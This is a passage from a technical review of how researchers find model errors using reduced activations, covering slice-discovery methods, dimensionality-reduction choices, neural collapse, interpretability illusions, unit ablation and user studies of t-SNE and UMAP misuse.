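Recent searches for errors in language and vision-language models rely less on clustering reduced activations and mostly look for natural faults rather than planted ones. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which of 18 language models pass or fail them, without using activations. The groups predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.88. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a tree search to look for recurring failures, and *Differences That Matter* (2025) trains an auditor model to generate images and questions that the vision-language model PaliGemma2 gets wrong.

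*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) does use activations, but through the features of a sparse autoencoder. It can find a weakness only if the autoencoder has a feature for the relevant concept. None of these results is directly comparable to the scores for image classifiers, because counting confirmed errors is easier than measuring the share of all faults that a method found.

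### Whether fewer dimensions help

Reducing the activations speeds up clustering, but the time saved is small compared with training time. GEORGE's clustering stage took between 1 and 17 minutes, while training its first network took between 9 minutes and 3 hours. On CelebA, clustering unreduced 2,048-dimensional vectors from another network took 46 minutes, including the time to compute them.

Accuracy is a better reason to reduce dimensionality. Plumb and colleagues tested whether reduction improves it by running PlaneSpot on 50 SpotCheck networks, changing only the reduction.

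| Reduction | Dimensions | Blind spots found |
|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 85% |
| scvis | 4 | 86% |
| scvis | 8 | 66% |
| scvis | 16 | 53% |
| t-SNE | 2 | 86% |
| PCA | 2 | 70% |

Two dimensions did as well as four and much better than 16. A 16-dimensional embedding has room for everything in a two-dimensional one, so the extra dimensions did not necessarily contain only noise. The clustering step may be the problem. PlaneSpot fits a Gaussian to each cluster, and if the Gaussian can have any orientation and shape, describing it takes 9 parameters in three dimensions (two plus confidence) and 170 in 17. PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters by a criterion that penalises extra parameters, so in 17 dimensions it would tend to choose fewer, larger clusters and merge blind spots.

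Chen and colleagues got roughly equal results from activation clustering with 6, 10 and 14 components, probably because their two groups were far apart. They argue that reduction is necessary because distances become less informative in high dimensions, but they report no test on unreduced activations. Neither study tried 50 dimensions.

The type of reduction can matter as much as the number of dimensions. In the table, PCA found 15 to 16 percentage points fewer of the blind spots than scvis and t-SNE did with the same two dimensions. On the COCO photographs, PCA found 33 per cent and the other two each found 48 per cent. Scvis and t-SNE favour close neighbours, and a blind spot is often a small group of similar images that contributes little to the total variance.

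Other results show that reduction can hurt. Sohoni and colleagues found that UMAP usually improved their clusters, but the 2,048-dimensional vectors did somewhat better without it. On CelebA, these unreduced vectors raised accuracy on the worst subgroup to 87.3 per cent, compared with 53.7 for the standard version of GEORGE. They did worse on the other three data sets, where information specific to the task seems to have mattered more. Their silhouette scores were lower on all four data sets, so an evaluator choosing by silhouette score would have rejected them on CelebA, where they were the better option.

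MCSD's results on dcbench also count against a general rule that fewer dimensions are better. Across these studies, two dimensions seem to suit programs that fit clusters to small groups, while a method that works directly with each point's neighbours can do well without any reduction.

### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Plumb and colleagues tried less artificial ways to create a blind spot and mostly failed. When they mislabelled half of the relevant training images instead of all of them, only 36 of 50 networks learned the intended blind spots. With 30 per cent mislabelled, 5 did. When they left the relevant images out of the training data, none did. The faults in the main test are therefore much more extreme than most natural ones, and methods that scored highly on SpotCheck would probably do worse on natural faults.

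Backdoors show a similar difference. Some normally trained networks respond to particular patterns as if someone had planted a trigger, although nobody poisoned their data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied Chen and colleagues' activation clustering to such cases. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without the pattern overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than affected ones. The method depends on mislabelled training images forming their own group, and no such group exists when the weakness arises without poisoning.

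Even a planted fault may not match its description. On Waterbirds, the known weak groups are birds on the wrong background, but Konforti and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of the land birds on water were classified correctly. The bird's size also mattered. A method that flagged medium-sized land birds beside a lake might describe the fault better than the official label, yet score lower for leaving out the other land birds on water.

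*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) used more realistic planted causes of failure, such as poor lighting and badly configured cameras. It compared 99 combinations of image features, reductions and clustering methods on six tasks, including detecting drowsy drivers and children left in cars. The best combination used UMAP and a clustering method that finds dense regions. On average, 94.3 per cent of the images in a cluster shared a cause of failure, and the clusters captured 96.7 per cent of the causes. But this combination took its features from networks trained for other purposes, not from the network under test. Its clusters showed which failing images looked alike. That was enough to identify bad lighting, but it might not reveal a fault in how the network processes an image.

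Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect natural faults to leave a trace in the tested network's activations. If two subgroups had the same distribution of activations in the last hidden layer, the network would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore implies a difference in the activations, though a two-dimensional embedding may discard the direction in which they differ.

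Evaluators rarely have a list of a model's natural faults to check a method's results against. *GH-ESD* (2025) provides a partial one, a benchmark of weak groups that experts defined from real failures in locating and outlining objects. Its own search method uses vision-language models to test hypotheses about the errors instead of clustering activations. For most models, an evaluator can only check each flagged group on new images. Accuracy within the group can't replace this check, because these methods select for errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90 per cent of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10 per cent would make the classifier appear to fail on all such photographs.

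## Whether an embedding shows what the network computes

PlaneSpot and similar methods succeed if the inputs they group together have a high error rate. Finding these groups is not enough to explain the errors, because even an embedding that is completely faithful to the activations can show patterns that have no effect on the network's output.

The network computes its class scores from the last hidden layer's activation vector $h$ as $Wh+b$, so moving $h$ by $\delta$ changes the scores by $W\delta$. With 512 units and ten classes, $W$ has only ten rows, so $W\delta=0$ for every $\delta$ in a space of at least 502 dimensions. If two clusters differ only by such a $\delta$, the network gives them the same scores, however far apart they are.

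Patterns that a network doesn't use can come from its inputs. Even Rauber and colleagues' untrained network kept different digits fairly well apart. For an example from language, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT language model with random weights and applied PCA to each layer. Some components correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The paper deliberately made no correction for testing many components, and 100 such tests would give about five false findings on average. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans from a dead fish found apparent responses to photographs of people. A classifier trained on the BERT model's activations also had some success at predicting sentiment, probably because random weights still preserve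 information about which words a sentence contains.

### Neural collapse

Training produces class clusters of its own. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a classifier already labels almost all its training images correctly. They used seven image collections and three architectures, and found the same four changes in the last hidden layer, which they called neural collapse:

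- The activation vectors of a class's training images converge on the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the lowest value that all pairs can share. For ten classes this is −0.11, or an angle of about 96 degrees.

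Neat clusters are therefore the expected result of long training. After complete collapse, the silhouette score of the training images would be 1 for every data set. All class averages would also be equally far apart, but a two-dimensional plot can show equal distances between at most three classes. If cats then appeared next to dogs in the plot, that would not indicate that the network responds to them more similarly than to other classes. Collapse also removes subgroups within a class, so an evaluator who embeds training images could miss a division like the one between light and dark house numbers.

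The clusters can form even when the labels are meaningless. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. Large enough networks memorised the random labels and showed the same collapse. An embedding of their activations on the training images should show ten separate clusters, each with a random mix of cats, ships, trucks and the other classes.

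Much of the theory leaves out the inputs and treats the last layer's activations as numbers that training can set freely. Under this simplification, collapse follows from minimising the loss. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) removes the simplification for a small architecture and still proves that training makes the activations within each class converge.

Papyan and colleagues observed that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial changes improved as collapse progressed, and they attributed both improvements to it. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute the link. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class averages collapsed for the training images but not for the test images. In some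 of their experiments, networks with more collapse had last-layer activations that were less useful for a new task. *A Geometric Analysis* also found that three training methods all led to collapse but to notably different test accuracy. A plot of training images is therefore a poor way to rank networks, and held-out images are better for any embedding meant to show what a network has learned.

### Important features that take up little variance

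Neural collapse can make a pattern conspicuous without making it informative. The reverse also happens, when a network depends on something that the plot hardly shows. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, demonstrated this with networks whose tasks they had designed. In the simplest experiment, a network received 32 inputs that were each 0 or 1 and had to report two features:

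$$f_{\text{easy}} = x_1,\qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature was a copy of one input. The hard feature was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1, so changing any one of the four changed its value. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. Each feature had its own output, so both were equally important to the task, and the trained network predicted both perfectly on new inputs.

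The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that in a network of this type the easy feature explained over 50 per cent and the hard one around 5 per cent. In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly, and the hard feature was not visible. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network computed only the easy feature, when it computed both.

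An output layer can use both features despite such differences in variance. Suppose the easy feature sets one unit to 3 or −3, and the hard feature sets another to 1 or −1. If both values of each feature are equally common, the first unit has 90 per cent of the variance, and a one-dimensional PCA plot shows only that unit. The output layer can still recover both features from the signs of the two units.

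t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA when there was one easy feature. As Lampinen and colleagues added more easy features, the hard one became difficult to find in t-SNE plots too, while the easy ones formed extremely clear clusters.

To check that the network used both features, they computed the difference between its activations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Doing this for the easy feature could reverse every answer about it without changing any answer about the hard one. The same worked for the hard feature unless the change was extremely large, and reversing the answers took a much smaller change. The visible clusters therefore reflected features the network used, but their size didn't indicate how much those features affected its answers.

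Easy features take up more variance partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Evaluators are often looking for rare cases, and these results suggest that a network's response to them may be hard to see in an embedding.

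The bias does not always favour easy features. In some convolutional networks, colour, the easiest property to learn, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, shape accounted for more variance than colour in the same task, although the networks also learned colour first. One common training method with moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard feature. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that whatever is missing from the plot is difficult to learn.

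This problem also affects comparisons between networks. When the researchers compared networks by the pairwise similarities of their activations, two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. The same caution applies to CKA, which Li and Scheidegger used to check their similarity score.

The 2025 paper adds the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A system built this way could give correct answers even though no one without the key could learn anything from its internal values. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, so the example shows a limit on what one can prove from activations more than a realistic worry about trained networks.

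### Putting reduced activations back into the network

If a few dimensions contain everything the network uses, it should behave the same when the rest are removed. In the two-feature network, keeping only the first two principal components preserved every answer about the easy feature but reduced accuracy on the hard feature to chance. Restoring it required at least four components. The test can miss such a loss if the test inputs are too familiar.

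In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings such as "([]{})", where each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers studied the second attention layer, which compares a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each earlier token to determine how much information to take from each. They kept only the leading dimensions of the keys and queries, using a decomposition closely related to PCA, and ran the network with these reduced vectors.

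With four dimensions, the reduced network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original network was still nearly perfect, but the reduced one often disagreed with it. The leading dimensions captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which were enough for the patterns seen in training, but new patterns required finer distinctions.

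Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The researchers made the attention layer take information only from the highest-scoring token. This version performed the same as the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better, so an evaluator who relied on it would have overestimated the original network's performance on those strings.

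The test was repeated on larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java code, with one attention component reduced at a time. The reduced networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. When one component, which seemed to copy earlier text, was reduced to 16 dimensions, agreement on repeated names fell to 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for the other languages. More deeply nested Java code showed no such gap, so unfamiliar inputs do not always reveal the effect of removing dimensions.

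These networks were small, and the researchers computed the reduction from training examples only. Including unfamiliar inputs might have preserved more of what mattered. Still, the reduced versions were least reliable on inputs unlike those already tested, and evaluators usually want to know how a model will behave on such inputs.

Running this test on a two-dimensional embedding requires a way to turn a position in the plot back into an activation vector. Standard t-SNE has none, the standard UMAP software offers an approximate one, and an autoencoder has its decoder. With an autoencoder, an evaluator can replace $h$ in the network with the decoder's output $g(f(h))$, and the resulting loss of accuracy shows how much the two-number code leaves out. Pardo and colleagues did not report this test for their classifiers.

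### Removing units from the network

Removing units tests more directly whether part of a network matters. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, combined this test with UMAP. They trained the same convolutional architecture on handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. For each network, they mapped all 17,280 units by their responses to about 10,000 test images.

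They coloured the map by how active each unit was on an image of a given class, how selectively it responded to that class, and how much its removal changed the accuracy for that class. Each colouring showed clusters, but the clusters did not match. The units that responded most selectively to a class were not necessarily the most active, and neither measure reliably identified the units whose removal lowered accuracy the most. Removing a few units improved accuracy for one class of clothing.

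The study grouped units with UMAP but did not remove these groups. For larger removals, the researchers disabled a random half of a layer and averaged the loss of accuracy over 100 random choices. The effects differed greatly between classes. In the network for Japanese characters, one removal from the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for one character and 0.4 points for another.

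This damage barely changed the neighbourhood hit for embeddings of the later hidden layers, and only the output layer's embedding clearly deteriorated. However, the character that lost 0.4 points had formed a single cluster in the intact network and no longer did after the damage. Reporting the neighbourhood hit for each class would give stronger evidence, because a 30-point fall for one of ten classes lowers the average by only 3 points.

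An earlier paper from the same group, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), found a closer connection between position in the embedding and behaviour. Removing single units from a small digit classifier cut accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for some digits. In the t-SNE plot, most of the newly misclassified images within a class were close together instead of spread throughout it. Similar images seem to have depended on the same unit.

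These losses are easy to miss in overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on accuracy for some classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a loss of 30 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

To test whether a cluster of units works as a group, an evaluator would have to remove the cluster and, separately, the same number of random units, then compare the effects. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) made this kind of comparison in an audio model, but chose the units by their responses to musical genres instead of by an embedding. Switching off 26 units shared by classical music and jazz affected classification more than switching off random units did, and it improved accuracy on country and pop.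 In contrast, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes two clusters of four units each whose complete removal hardly changed the network's accuracy.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) give a general reason to expect such mismatches. They distinguish "features of the activations", which help describe how activation vectors are distributed, from "features of the model", which the network uses in its computations. They argue that methods such as PCA or sparse autoencoders, when applied to one layer's activations in isolation, will tend to find features of the activations.

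One of their examples is a network that computes a function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, on data that happen to lie along a complicated curve. Even if the network treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated, its activations will follow a curve because they are a transformation of the inputs. An evaluator could mistake this curve for something the network had learned.

In another example, a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, which an embedding could show as four clusters. The clusters would be compatible with later layers using colour and shape separately or treating the four combinations as unrelated categories. A sparse autoencoder's objective would favour the four combinations, regardless of how the network uses the layer, because that description needs one active feature per input instead of two.

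Their clearest example is a layer of ten units that helps to compute $x^2$:

$$a_i=\max(0,\,w_ix+b_i),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{10} v_i a_i\approx x^2$$

Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output, and the weights $v_i$ determine that direction. But the activations $a_i$ do not depend on $v_i$. A second network with the same $w_i$ and $b_i$ but different $v_i$ could approximate $x^3$. Every embedding method would give the same picture for both networks, apart from random variation between runs.

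Training adjusts a network's earlier and later weights to suit each other, so they are not independent in this way. The examples prove that an embedding can mislead, but not how often it does. Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument and say this is why their title contains "may".

Several readers replied that interventions can identify the features a model uses. Changing a feature does give some evidence of whether it has an effect, but changing a direction close to one the model uses would also have an effect, so the test does not establish that the researcher has found the right description.

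Another reader argued that knowing a model represents "red" and "square" is valuable even if the model combines them differently. The authors objected that the same defence would apply to the raw units, which describe the activations perfectly, and that working out how the model combines features is the main task. The reader answered that people can understand "red" and "square" but not a list of raw activations. The reader's point is stronger when the goal is debugging. If an embedding groups mislabelled images together, correcting their labels is worthwhile even if the network doesn't use the pattern that grouped them.

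The discussion also produced a partial remedy, which is to use gradients as well as activations. In the example with ten units, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations points exactly along the weights $v_i$, so a method that uses both can find the direction that affects the output. Carter and colleagues had already done something similar in their activation atlases, where they used gradients to label each cell with the class it supported.

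Activations alone can sometimes show what a network computes. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 artificial stripe-detecting filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. ICA recovered all three properties from the filters' activations, PCA missed the angle, and two other methods found none. In the first layer of InceptionV1, ICA found all seven properties that the researchers expected from earlier work, and PCA found five. The researchers identified these properties by looking at synthetic images, and they warn that people are more likely to notice what they already expect. They did not test whether changing the activations changed the output.

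### Testing whether a visible cluster matters

Embedding the activations of untrained copies of the network on the same inputs shows whether training produced a cluster. The architecture, layer, reduction method and settings should stay the same, and several copies are better than one because random weights vary. Methods that seem more sophisticated than a scatterplot need this comparison just as much. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores for the features of sparse autoencoders do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only one block of the network, or using a partly trained version, to find out where a pattern arises.

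A cluster that also appears in the untrained copies may still reflect a feature that the trained network uses. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier could decode the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy, and the trained network used that feature.

To test whether an embedding separates the classes better than chance, an evaluator can keep the embedding fixed, shuffle the labels among its points and recompute the neighbourhood hit. If the labels were unrelated to the points' positions, the true labels would score higher than all of 99 shuffles with a probability of only 1 in 100. This is a weak test, since an untrained network can also pass it.

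Retraining the network on shuffled labels is more informative, because it shows whether a pattern depends on the true labels. The evaluator should compare held-out images, since the training images will cluster by whatever labels the network has memorised. If a group of held-out images appears whether the network was trained on true or shuffled labels, the group is not evidence that the network has learned the task.

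Neither comparison shows whether the network uses the cluster, which requires an intervention. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activation vectors of two clusters, an evaluator can move an input from one towards the other by replacing its activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h+\lambda(\mu_B-\mu_A)$$

and observe how the output changes as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar replacement to change where a language model broke a line. The averages should come from one half of the inputs and the test from the other half, with random directions of the same length as a control.

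For the last hidden layer, a calculation is enough, because the full shift changes the class scores by exactly $W(\mu_B-\mu_A)$. Suppose that shifting from the average light 3 to the average dark 3 lowers the score for 3 by 0.1 relative to every other digit, and that the score for 3 is usually 6 higher than the next-highest score. The shift would then almost never change the predicted digit, even if the two clusters are obvious in the plot.

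When a change to an earlier layer has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may compensate for the change. An effect can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that replacing part of an activation vector can have the intended result by activating an alternative pathway, which they call an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition would also reject intuitively correct explanations, and that the reported cases result from the training and evaluation used in the experiments. Until this is settled, small shifts that stay within the range of activations from real inputs are safer than large ones.

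An intervention also tests only the pattern that researchers choose to change. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that this is usually a pattern that PCA or clustering has already made visible, so researchers can confirm each one and still miss others. They recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known patterns explain. In the two-feature network, this check would quickly show that moving inputs between the visible clusters never changes the answers about the hard feature.

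## How researchers read and misread embeddings

Even if an embedding is accurate and shows a pattern that the network uses, a viewer may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Few researchers have tested how often this happens. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) categorises 542 papers that present visualisations for increasing trust in AI models. Of these, 196 had no evaluation and only 27 had a comparative one. De Bodt and colleagues say that user studies of embeddings have been relatively rare, and ask for larger ones in which participants explore data with a specific goal. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers on the reliability of dimensionality reduction and finds that many proposed new methods but few dealt with evaluation or interpretation.

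### Seven tasks and the methods that suit them

The most detailed evidence on how researchers use embeddings comes from Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They reviewed 136 papers in visual analytics, a field that combines automatic analysis with interactive graphics. The papers were published in major visualisation journals and conferences since 2008, the year t-SNE appeared. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found different habits in biology, chemistry, physics and business, where PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP.

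Jeon and colleagues sorted the uses of embeddings into seven tasks. They used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods preserve the structure each task depends on. The examples in the table apply these tasks to a network's activations.

| Task | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Find neighbours | Which images have activations like this one's? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find outliers | Which images do not fit their group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
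| Find clusters | Does this class split into groups? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Compare distances between points | Is this image closer to image A or to image B? | PCA, MDS |
| Judge class separation | How well does the network separate cats from dogs? | PCA, MDS |
| Compare distances between clusters | Are the cats closer to the dogs or to the trucks? | PCA, MDS |
| Compare densities | Do the activations vary more among cats or among trucks? | PCA, MDS |

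Misuse here means applying a method to a task it does not suit. Papers that looked for neighbours, outliers or clusters mostly used a suitable method. Papers with any of the other four tasks used a suitable method much less often, because many of them also used t-SNE or UMAP. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse, but about half the uses of PCA and MDS were misuse too. The pattern was similar among papers published after two influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out in 2016 and 2019.

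Judging how well a model separates classes is the most common use of embeddings in model evaluation, but it is one of the tasks for which t-SNE and UMAP are unsuitable. Although Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods show well whether classes mix, the methods exaggerate the distance between classes. A reader can reasonably conclude from a t-SNE plot that some cats lie among the dogs, but not that a wide margin separates the trucks from the ships.

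Switching to PCA can also mislead, because classes that overlap in the plot may separate along a later component. Jeon and colleagues warn that their guidance on which method suits which task is only a heuristic, and that PCA becomes less faithful when the data are far from Gaussian. An evaluator who needs the distance between two classes can calculate it from the activation vectors instead of estimating it from a plot.

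The review shows how often researchers risked a false conclusion, but not how often they reached one. It classifies each use by method alone, partly because nearly all the studies left out their settings and seeds, although the settings also matter. The two people who sorted the papers also had to use judgement. Their initial agreement was a kappa of 0.62, and they settled their differences in three rounds of discussion.

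### Why researchers choose t-SNE and UMAP

In the same review, 44 per cent of the papers did not justify their choice of method. Among those that justified t-SNE, the most common reason was that it represents the data faithfully, followed by its popularity. Papers also cited faithfulness when using t-SNE or UMAP for tasks that depend on distances. One paper described t-SNE as stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity allows runs from different starting positions to produce different pictures.

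Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, half from visual analytics and half from other fields such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Several regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar method. Five had followed recommendations from colleagues, and one of the 12 had used UMAP on an advisor's suggestion without checking it. Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Four knew of no methods besides these three, and two of those four could hardly tell them apart.

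The most worrying finding for model evaluation is that eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings by hand until the plot was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four did this without understanding what the settings do. A plot tuned this way is not independent evidence that a network separates its classes.

The researchers also asked eight specialists in dimensionality reduction why published warnings had not worked. Five said it was because t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained software, while the alternatives are hard to find and run. Two suspected that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters. *DumbleDR* (2021) studied this kind of preference by asking people to pick "good" and "misleading" plots of image data, then looking for measurable properties that predict their choices.

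The samples were small, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each habit is. The specialists had written papers on the misuse of these methods, so it is unsurprising that all eight agreed it persists.

Jeon and colleagues advise practitioners to decide on the task first, then pick a method and a quality measure to match. They recommend tuning the settings by that measure instead of by eye, and finally marking the points that the plot places badly.

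### How accurately people read clusters and distances

In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how well people perform four of these tasks. Their 60 participants, mostly graduate students, saw eight data sets, each reduced by 12 methods, giving 96 plots per task. Points were grey unless a task required a marked point or cluster. Participants answered by drawing a loop around a group of points.

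Precision is the share of the circled points that belonged to the correct cluster, and recall is the share of the correct cluster that the participant circled. The correct answers came from the class labels and from distances and densities in the original data.

| Task | Best precision | Average precision, 12 methods | Average recall, 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find all clusters | 89% (UMAP) | 69% | 67% |
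| Find the cluster of a marked point | 86% (UMAP) | 67% | 74% |
| Find the cluster nearest to a marked one | 44% (UMAP) | 32% | 60% |
| Find the densest cluster | 41% (t-SNLE, a linear version of t-SNE) | 29% | 46% |

t-SNE came close to UMAP on the first two tasks, with a precision of 85 per cent on both. Participants did much worse at comparing distances and densities, whatever the method. An evaluator who switches from UMAP to PCA to see which classes are close together should therefore not expect to read the answer reliably from the new plot.

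This study gives mixed evidence that people compare cluster distances more accurately with PCA than with t-SNE or UMAP, although Jeon and colleagues cite it in support of that claim. On this task, PCA had higher recall than UMAP (74 per cent against 54) but lower precision (39 per cent against 44). A plot that merges several clusters would tend to produce high recall and low precision, because a loop around the merged group includes wrong clusters along with the right one. Xia and colleagues had predicted that PCA would be the best method for comparing distances and densities, and they rejected both predictions. Jeon and colleagues also cite computational benchmarks, which better support using PCA to compare distances.

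The participants also ranked the 12 plots of each data set by how well they separated clusters. UMAP came first, t-SNE second and PCA tenth. The ranking of the methods correlated at about 0.75 with how accurately people had found clusters, so the preference has some basis. But people could not see when a plot had split one real cluster into two, and such a plot may have looked better to them than an accurate one. Experience may help, since Xia and colleagues mention earlier work in which experts judged the quality of embeddings fairly consistently and novices did not.

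The high scores for finding clusters probably overstate how well an evaluator would do. The researchers chose data sets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one plot. Another 20 people, who knew the number and size of the classes, had selected the best settings for t-SNE, UMAP and six other methods. PCA has no such settings to improve. The data sets were also small, with at most 1,083 points, and none consisted of a network's activations.

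### Two kinds of outlier

Jeon and colleagues describe t-SNE and UMAP as the best methods for spotting outliers, citing Xia and colleagues' user study. Their claim about t-SNE seems to contradict Bergam and colleagues' theorem, which limits how isolated any point can look in a t-SNE plot.

In the task from Xia and colleagues that Jeon and colleagues rely on, participants saw a plot with one point marked in red and circled the cluster it belonged to. The researchers made this difficult by picking a point near the boundary of its cluster. Their result therefore shows that people can place an ambiguous member of a group. The theorem concerns points that are far from every group, and Xia and colleagues did not ask anyone to find an outlier.

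Suppose a network classifies photographs of animals. A photograph of a dog that resembles a cat may have activations on the border between the two classes. t-SNE can show this, because it only has to place the point near the right neighbours. A photograph of television static may have activations far from those of any animal, but t-SNE still gives it neighbours and may draw it at the edge of the cats. An evaluator would notice the dog but could miss the static. Many of the stray points that Rauber and colleagues examined, such as the 3 beside the cluster of 5s, were ambiguous, like the dog.

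Under the theorem, a small gap may still set an isolated point apart, but in practice that gap can disappear. When Bergam and colleagues added 1, 10 and 100 outliers to two Gaussian clusters, t-SNE drew the outliers as essentially part of the clusters. PCA kept them apart, but they dominated the plot and obscured the clusters. It is therefore better to look for isolated inputs in activation space before embedding the rest.

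There is still no direct evidence on how well people find isolated points in t-SNE or UMAP plots.

### Describing what a model gets wrong

Programs such as PlaneSpot and Domino find groups of images on which a model does badly, but a person has to work out what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any faults in it. For each of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli, they took four groups from PlaneSpot, four from Domino and four random sets of errors.

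Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of images without knowing which method had produced the groups. They saw the 20 most typical images in each group and described where they thought the network did badly. Three students described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to find photographs of the same object that fitted the description, and confirmed the matches by hand. They found enough photographs to judge 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the accuracy of the network being evaluated was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on photographs of the object in general. They also used CLIP to find the comparison photographs, because its searches tend to return easy images. The network being evaluated detected the broccoli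 in 88 per cent of the photographs that CLIP ranked highest for "broccoli", but in only 58 per cent of all the broccoli photographs.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The groups found by Domino and PlaneSpot had significantly more images that matched the description than random sets of errors did. The share of correct descriptions differed significantly only between Domino and the random sets. PlaneSpot's result is the most relevant here because Plumb and colleagues designed it to cluster a two-dimensional embedding of the tested network's own activations. But the students saw only the images, not the embedding. Domino also differs from PlaneSpot in several ways, including its use of CLIP's activations, so the experiment does not show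 that reducing the activations to two dimensions made PlaneSpot less helpful.

Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Among those that fitted at least 15 of the 20, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all descriptions of PlaneSpot and Domino groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the programs select for errors, while the model may correctly classify most of the images that fit the description. A scatterplot that shows only errors can mislead in the same way. If the plot also includes the correctly classified images, the reader can at least see whether they lie among the errors.

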